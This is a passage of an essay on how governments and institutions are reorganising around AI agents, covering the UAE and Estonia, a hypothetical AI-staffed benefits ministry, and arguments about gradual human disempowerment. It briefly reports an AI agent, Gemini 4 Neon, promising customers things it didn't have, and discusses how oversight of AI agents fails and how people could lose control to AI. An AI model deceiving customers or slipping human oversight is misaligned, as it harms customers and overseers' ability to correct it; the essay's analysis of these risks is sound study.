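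Last, Carvalho wants democracies outside the United States to develop their own AI systems and the computers that run them, so that they don't lose too much tax revenue and American companies can't cut off their access. Denmark has built a supercomputer called Gefion, and Japan, France and India have similar projects. But Gefion runs on chips from Nvidia, an American company that is also involved in the Japanese and Indian projects. Owning the machines gives a country control over how it uses them, but not over the supply of new ones. The plan could also increase the risk of a despotic state, since a government that owns its country's most powerful AI could use it against its own citizens.

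### Building new institutions beside the old

In Hyperdimensional's *The Future and Its Friends*, Dean Ball considers whether to reform old institutions or start from scratch. He compares science today to a baker who buys a thousand home ovens to make a thousand cakes a day. A factory would work much better, but nobody could build one by improving a kitchen. Ball imagines laboratories in which robots and AI run millions of experiments at once and people mostly choose the questions. He expects some old institutions to adapt and new ones to outcompete others, "sometimes viciously." The Foundation for American Innovation's *Before Leviathan Wakes* (2026) goes further and suggests that AI might one day perform enough of the state's core functions to make new forms of civilization possible.

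One reader of Ball's essay objected that AI-run institutions could be even more opaque, metric-driven, and unaccountable than the ones people already dislike. The reader also doubted that AI-run institutions were inevitable, since people often say that about technologies they stand to profit from.

When reformers build a new institution from scratch alongside the old one, the old one keeps working if the new one fails. Mahmud II gave up that protection when he destroyed the Janissaries. But a new institution can provoke the people it threatens, as it did under Selim III. The approach suits laboratories better than courts, because two laboratories can compete freely, while two courts with power over the same dispute need a rule about which one prevails.

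### What governments have begun

In his speech *Move fast, Fix things* (2026), the British minister Darren Jones promised "a complete rewiring of the state" and admitted that the public tends not to believe such promises. The most detailed plan for such a rewiring is *The Agentic State*, by Ilves, Kilian and colleagues (2025). Luukas Ilves is a former chief information officer of Estonia. According to Defense One (2025), the paper argues for autonomous decision-making in many government processes. Boost's *The future of government in an agent-driven world* (2026) summarizes the paper's aim as a government driven by outcomes instead of process. For example, an agency would be responsible for getting eligible people their benefits, not for whether staff had completed each step.

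However, people also use required procedures to challenge government decisions. It is much easier for someone who loses a benefit to show that an official skipped a required hearing than to show that the whole system gets poor results. Plans like this therefore need to give people another way to contest decisions, and they will probably have to keep some required procedures.

#### The United Arab Emirates

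The UAE cabinet has approved a strategy to transform half of the government's sectors, services and processes with AI agents within two years, as Faisal (2026) reports in *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*. Federal bodies will build and run their agents on a shared platform, FedAI, whose first 17 partners include Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud. The government also plans to train more than 80,000 employees, according to Ata in *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI*.

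A national committee runs the project, and a shared platform moves some control over technology from individual ministries to the centre. This is a real change of organization, but it is less clear that authority over decisions has moved. *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) reports that the slogan at the project's August workshop for federal officials was "Human leads, AI enables." A ministry could also meet a target for transformed processes by putting an agent into each step of an old procedure, which would be adopting tools on a very large scale without restructuring the work.

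Hammond discussed the UAE and Estonia as possible models on a podcast from Forethought, a research organization. The UAE can move fast partly because it has no elected legislature that can block laws, and most of its residents are foreigners who can't vote. A listener found the UAE a bleak model because it probably supports a militia in Sudan's civil war, which the UAE denies. The UAE's example may show how quickly a government can reorganize around AI, but not whether a free society could do so and stay free.

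#### Estonia

Estonia has started with the agents that people use rather than the state's own. In June 2026 the prime minister backed a plan for digital identities that would let AI act for people, companies and organizations within set limits, according to the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026). An official register would link each agent's code to a person, so that authorities could check whom it was acting for. The change to procedure would be modest but important, because offices could knowingly deal with an agent instead of guessing whether a person had sent the form.

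The government allowed 12 days for comments on the draft law. Practitioners, state agencies and lawyers criticized it, according to Деловые ведомости's *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах* (2026). Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) describes warnings that the register could create security risks and fail to meet its goals. The government then narrowed the plan so that at first only individuals will be able to register, with one agent each, and officials will see how this works before going further. The cabinet approved the bill on November 12. Teige's *Estonia's Code for AI* (2026) raises the harder question of who authorized a particular action. A code can link an agent to its owner without proving that the owner agreed to a purchase.

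Fast reform could lock in a poor design, because a national code will be expensive to change once banks and agencies have built their systems around it. Starting small is a good answer to this worry. Ilves and colleagues make a similar reply when they call their first version a starting point. They published a revised one within five months, but a national identity system is harder to replace than a paper.

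Estonia has also had to fix safeguards in a system already in use. Its Financial Intelligence Unit used a digital register to obtain bank statements without an adequate legal basis, until a minister suspended its access in summer 2025. Parliament approved proper rules only in October 2026, according to Daily Baltic's *Parliament approves rules for financial intelligence unit to regain bank-data access* (2026). The finance minister thought the suspension disproportionate because the unit went without the register for more than a year. Both positions had merit, but writing the rules before opening the register would have avoided most of the trouble.

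Estonia already has a better safeguard, a data tracker that lets people see which agencies have looked at their records. It has exposed several cases of misuse, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026). The government wants to extend it to about 300 databases, including those of the police. But agencies take part voluntarily for now, and the tracker covers 22 databases nine years after it opened to the public. By contrast, the plan for agent identities went from an advisory board to a cabinet bill in less than five months.

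## What survival means, and where the comparison with the nineteenth century fails

A government could rebuild its agencies around AI, keep up with every rival and still leave its citizens worse off. Premise 4 denies this, since it says that a restructured institution still serves the people it exists to protect. People can mean four different things when they say that an institution has survived:

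- It keeps its legal identity, meaning its name, powers and duties in law.
- It keeps its function, such as paying pensions or defending a border.
- The same people stay in charge.
- It goes on serving the same people.

In quiet times an institution usually does all four, so nobody needs to tell them apart. Deep reform can separate them.

Japan remained a state throughout the Meiji reforms and kept its independence, so it survived in both identity and function. But the shogun and the lords lost power, mostly to samurai who had ranked below them, and the samurai as a class lost their stipends. Commoners gained some rights but had little say in how the government spent their taxes or used the sons it conscripted.

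The domains fared worse. Satsuma legally ceased to exist in 1871, but men from Satsuma helped run the national government for decades, which was a good exchange for them. But a samurai from a small domain who lost his stipend and never found a post might have felt that nothing he belonged to had survived.

Many monarchies survived after losing their power. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has no say in the rates or in how the government spends the money. The monarchy's power passed to a parliament that ordinary people could eventually vote for. Egypt's khedive also kept his throne after 1882, but a foreign official, the British consul-general, ran the country. We therefore can't tell from a ruler's loss of control whether the institution serves its people.

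Some people who worry about AI compare humanity's future to the fate of these kings, who kept their titles while real decisions moved elsewhere. The comparison fits later British monarchs better than those of the seventeenth century, when Charles I was executed in 1649 and James II was overthrown in 1688. No British monarch has refused to approve a bill since 1708, and the royal veto has lapsed without anyone abolishing it.

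### A ministry with one human in it

Suppose a ministry that pays disability benefits replaces all its staff with AI agents and keeps only the minister. It has the same name and legal duties, the same person is in charge, and payments probably arrive sooner. The ministry has clearly survived in three of the four senses, but whether it still serves disabled people depends on whether the minister can control the agents and whether anyone can control the minister.

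Say the agents decide 10,000 cases a day and wrongly refuse 1 in 200, always because they misread the same medical form. If the minister checks 20 random cases a day, the chance of seeing none of the wrong refusals is

0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.90

After 20 working days, about 1,000 people will have lost their benefits, and the minister will have seen about two of their cases, which may not look like a pattern. AI auditors could check every case, but they might misread the form too if they ran on the same model as the agents.

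More obedient agents would solve this problem, but they would also weaken a limit on presidential power. Rozenshtein (2025) argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that the difficulty of controlling nearly three million employees has limited American presidents more than any legal rule has. Officials delay orders, misinterpret them or never hear about them. A model trained on a president's speeches and executive orders could check every memo against the president's likely wishes, and even supply presidential opinions on wetland permits the president had never thought about. Rozenshtein thinks existing technology is good enough for this. In 2025, the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency used one of Meta's models to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering deferred resignation.

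The delays also protect people. Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* points out that officials can refuse an unlawful order because a later government might prosecute them or because they find the order repugnant. They also leak, which is how the public learned about the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib. AI agents lack these motives unless somebody builds in a substitute.

Some developers are trying to. Anthropic wants its Claude models to think of themselves as some of the "many hands" that an illegitimate seizure of power has always needed, and to refuse to help even if the request comes from Anthropic. This is a sensible aim, but copies of a model make a poor substitute for a crowd of officials. Suppose each of 100 officials has a 3 percent chance of refusing a particular unlawful order. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is

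1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

A hundred copies of one model will probably all refuse or all comply, so the chance of at least one refusal stays close to 3 percent. Real officials influence and frighten one another, so 95 percent is too high for them, but they still differ more than copies do. A minister could also switch to a supplier whose model refuses less often.

The ministry is still hypothetical. In April 2026 the US government's inventory listed 3,611 uses of AI in the executive branch, 1,818 of them deployed or in pilot, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. A count like this doesn't distinguish a tool that summarizes emails from one that decides claims.

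*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests a better test than counting decisions. People delegate all the time and lose nothing important as long as they can still set the main objectives, challenge decisions and change the arrangement. They are permanently disempowered only if they lose this influence and have no realistic way to regain it.

The ministry would probably pass the test in its first year, because Parliament could amend the law, claimants could appeal to a court, and the minister could rehire former staff. Fifteen years later, it could fail without any change in the law if few people still knew how to run a benefits office. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* calls this kind of loss "capability debt" and warns that removing junior jobs also removes the way people become experts.

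### Why institutions serve people

The minister's motives matter less if the government as a whole has strong reasons to look after disabled people. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI will weaken such reasons. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures now give people roughly what they want, though nothing guarantees this.
2. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, and partly because they can't function without people's work and thought.
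3. As AI replaces that work and thought, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Where an institution already gains by harming people, AI lets it do so more effectively.
5. Losses in one area spread to others. Companies that need fewer workers can spend their profits on lobbying, for example.
6. If this continues, people lose the ability to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

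Premise 4 depends most on the claim that institutions serve people partly because they need them. States have needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men in 1918, after conscripting many who didn't have it.

Governments have also made concessions because they feared their people. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) cites research by Aidt and Jensen, who found that European countries between 1820 and 1938 tended to extend the vote when revolution seemed more likely. In the 1880s, Bismarck introduced social insurance in Germany while banning the socialist party he was competing with. A ruler who makes a promise under threat of revolt can break it once the threat passes. The vote and legal rights to benefits make such promises harder to break.

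AI could weaken both motives. A government with automated factories would need fewer workers, and one with automated police would have less to fear from a crowd. Rulers have had to consider that soldiers might refuse to fire on protesters.

States that live on oil revenue offer some evidence of what happens when a government needs its people less. Drago, in *The Intelligence Curse*, points out that many do worse at raising ordinary citizens' living standards than countries with more varied economies. Similarly, Drago expects powerful people and organizations that live on income from AI to lose their reasons to pay for schools, salaries and welfare.

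*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) gives Norway as a counterexample. It is a democracy that puts oil profits into a fund that plausibly benefits most citizens. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and its economy still needs Norwegian workers. Norway is therefore good evidence that rights established early can survive a new source of wealth, but weaker evidence about a state that no longer needs its people.

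The same paper finds that wages can rise even while workers' share of income falls. If an economy produces 100 and workers get 60 percent, they have 60. If automation raises production to 200 and their share drops to 40 percent, they have 80. The paper estimates that workers' share in twelve industrialized economies is above the level that would maximize wages. People could therefore grow richer for some time while the economy depended on them less, which would make the loss of leverage hard to notice.

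Governments already support people they don't need as workers or soldiers. Pensioners, for example, do very well in many countries. They vote, they have working relatives, and most younger people expect to grow old. So need isn't the only reason governments support people, but pensioners have always lived in countries that needed almost everyone else.

### Votes, property and honest advice

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a detailed reply to the argument, begins with property. If AI does all the work but can't own anything, the income goes to the people who own the AI. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax those wages at more than half and give the money to people. People could also have AI invest for them, so they could share in the new economy without understanding it.

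This works only for people who already own a lot, and only while courts and police enforce their property rights. Everyone else would depend on tax-funded benefits, and therefore on the institutions whose loyalty is in question. Someone with a job can recover from losing their savings, but someone who lives entirely on investments or benefits may not be able to recover from losing those.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that power could become concentrated among a few owners, executives and officials. But it argues that these few would keep their power unless AI systems had the wrong aims, because truthful AI advisers would warn them and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. The reply guesses that everyone losing power to well-behaved AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong aims.

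That may be right, but it does little to support premise 4. If a few hundred people keep control and everyone else loses it, most institutions have still stopped serving the people they were supposed to protect. Whether those few hundred eventually lose control too matters little to a disabled person whose benefit has stopped, though it matters a great deal for humanity's long-term future.

The reply also argues that AI could represent ordinary people's political interests. This could help a lot, because a claimant with a good AI lawyer would be much harder to cheat than one who can't afford a lawyer. But if the minister's agents also decide appeals, a better-written appeal may achieve nothing.

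Competition is a further difficulty. When Wiblin, who interviews researchers for 80,000 Hours, put the point about ownership to David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, Duvenaud argued that even an AI perfectly aligned with its user wouldn't prevent a race to the bottom. For example, two firms might each be worth 3 to their owners if both keep people in charge. If only one hands control to AI, it is worth 4 and the other is worth 1, and if both do, each is worth 2. A truthful adviser should tell each owner to hand over control, whatever the other does, but if both follow that advice they will end up worse off than if both had ignored it.

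The owners could escape this problem by making an agreement that somebody enforces. Inside a country, a government can enforce one through an ordinary law, so the problem is worst between governments. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is more hopeful even about governments, because only a few countries lead in AI and they will deal with one another repeatedly.

People would still have their votes. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal form for AI-run companies, relies on people's power to elect representatives and regulate AI. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how that power could lose its effect even though elections continue. Representatives approve recommendations they can't understand, and the people who could have questioned those recommendations have left or lost the skill. In Sahoo's simulations, it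 takes 15 to 20 years for human capacity to fall too low to recover, or 25 to 35 with safeguards such as a right to contest decisions. The simulations depend on assumptions about a future nobody has seen, so the dates mean little, but the process is plausible, and Britain's royal veto lapsed in a similar way.

*Why do we need social singularity?* objects that people in these stories put up with too much. Textile workers smashed machines in 1811–12 and farm workers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. Today many of the workers under threat are skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing, and American screenwriters have already gone on strike for rules on AI. The paper also argues that people are unlikely to lose influence in the same way everywhere. The European Union's stronger protection for workers, for example, may absorb some of the shock.

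Resistance is a good reason to doubt that the process would be smooth. But the machine-breakers of both periods had little lasting direct effect, and strikes work only while employers need the strikers. People therefore have the most bargaining power before AI replaces them. By the time they understand the problem best, they may have the least power to address it, which counts against the suggestion in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that a slow problem can safely wait until people understand it better.

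Votes, property and courts could keep institutions loyal even to people they no longer need. Norway and the pensioners make this believable, but no country has tried it with most of its population. Premise 4 is more likely to hold if people secure a share of AI's income and a right of appeal to a human being while employers and governments still depend on them. Even then, people will have to keep defending both. *Crisis without Collapse* argues that redistribution in general lasts only as long as people do the political work of defending it.

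### Differences from the nineteenth century

Japan's reformers replaced some Japanese rulers with others, but an institution that reforms around AI may replace people altogether, so premise 4 is harder to satisfy now. Several other differences also affect how far the nineteenth-century cases apply, and some favour human institutions.

#### Aims

An AI agent may pursue the goal it is given in ways that neither its developer nor its owner wanted, as Gemini 4 Neon did when it promised customers things it didn't have. In this respect AI is more like the European officers whom Indian rulers hired than the rifles they bought, which fired wherever their owners pointed them. This difference mostly hurts the institution, which can acquire AI without fully controlling it.

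It could also help, because something that can act on aims can refuse an order. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that commanders will conclude that AI should replace human operators because it is faster and perhaps cheaper. It then raises the question of whether AI control of dangerous weapons could allow for disobedience, as human control does. Gunmakers never had to choose between the risk of a weapon that always obeys a bad commander and the risk of one that refuses any commander's orders for bad reasons.

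#### Suppliers

Japan learned to build its own ships and trained its own engineers to replace the foreign ones. But most institutions rent AI from a few companies and have no prospect of building their own. *Why do we need social singularity?* says that seven large American technology companies and a handful of others control leading AI research.

An institution whose staff are AI models rented from a company can lose them all at once. When the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, they were unavailable for 19 days. An office staffed entirely by one of them would have had to switch models or close.

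Governments have more power over suppliers than other customers do, but they can still get into disputes with them. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, discusses the Defense Department's decision to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In March a federal judge granted the company a preliminary injunction in the dispute. O'Keefe wants Congress to approve advanced AI before the executive branch uses it in the functions most open to abuse, which would leave less to private bargaining between a department and a company. A hospital or a city council lacks comparable power and usually has to accept a supplier's terms or go elsewhere.

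Dependence on AI suppliers weakens human institutions, but probably less than foreign debt weakened Egypt. Unlike Egypt's creditors, an AI company has no claim on a government's tax revenue. An institution can also download an open model and keep running it whatever the developer does later. It would fall behind as newer models came out, but it wouldn't suddenly lose the AI that does its work.

#### Speed

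Education was one of the most reliable ways to catch up in the nineteenth century. An army could train a peasant to use a modern rifle, and Japanese engineers could learn to do what British engineers did. But human institutions can't catch up with AI-driven organizations by education alone, because nobody can train people to work at the speed of AI. A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words. If a ministry's AI agents wrote a million words a day, the ministry would need nine people just to read everything once.

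Human institutions may not have to match AI's speed everywhere. Legislators have always made rules for far more decisions than they could review, and AI can help people find the cases that need attention. A government can also require a delay before an eviction or an account seizure takes effect. This would directly address a concern raised in Lawfare, that automated agencies could act before a court has time to stop them. A delay would do little harm to a benefits office, which has no rival to beat, but it could be fatal for an air-defence unit.

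#### Labour

Colonial powers needed the people they ruled. The East India Company relied on Indian soldiers and taxpayers, and it lost its territories after its soldiers rebelled. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026) argues that advanced AI could replace this kind of exploitation with exclusion, especially in poorer countries whose labour and markets the richest economies would no longer need. An AI-driven rival would have less reason to conquer people and force them to work, but it might still want their land or energy, and people would lose the power to hurt it by refusing to work. On balance, exclusion seems worse for people with little property, even if it makes conquest less likely.

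#### Law

Today's human institutions have one main advantage over the states that colonial powers threatened in the nineteenth century: they make the laws their challengers operate under. Britain could land troops in Egypt without Egypt's permission, but an AI-driven company needs a government to register it before it can own property or sue a customer who doesn't pay. The same government can tax it, inspect it and close it down.

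*How to Count AIs* proposes using this power to give AI-run businesses their own legal form, the "A-corp," with human owners. The owners would have little reason to let an A-corp spend its money on the AI's private goals, so their self-interest would help to police it. That protects the public only when its interests match the owners', and the public would still need regulators when they conflict.

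A government has this power only over organizations on its own territory. It can't revoke the registration of a foreign army, and companies can move to countries with looser rules. Governments may also hesitate to use the power if strict rules would drive away tax revenue. The East India Company existed by royal charter, and Parliament gradually brought it under control, starting when the Company needed a loan. A government that relied on a few AI companies for most of its revenue, and for the agents that ran its offices, would be in a much weaker position than Parliament was.
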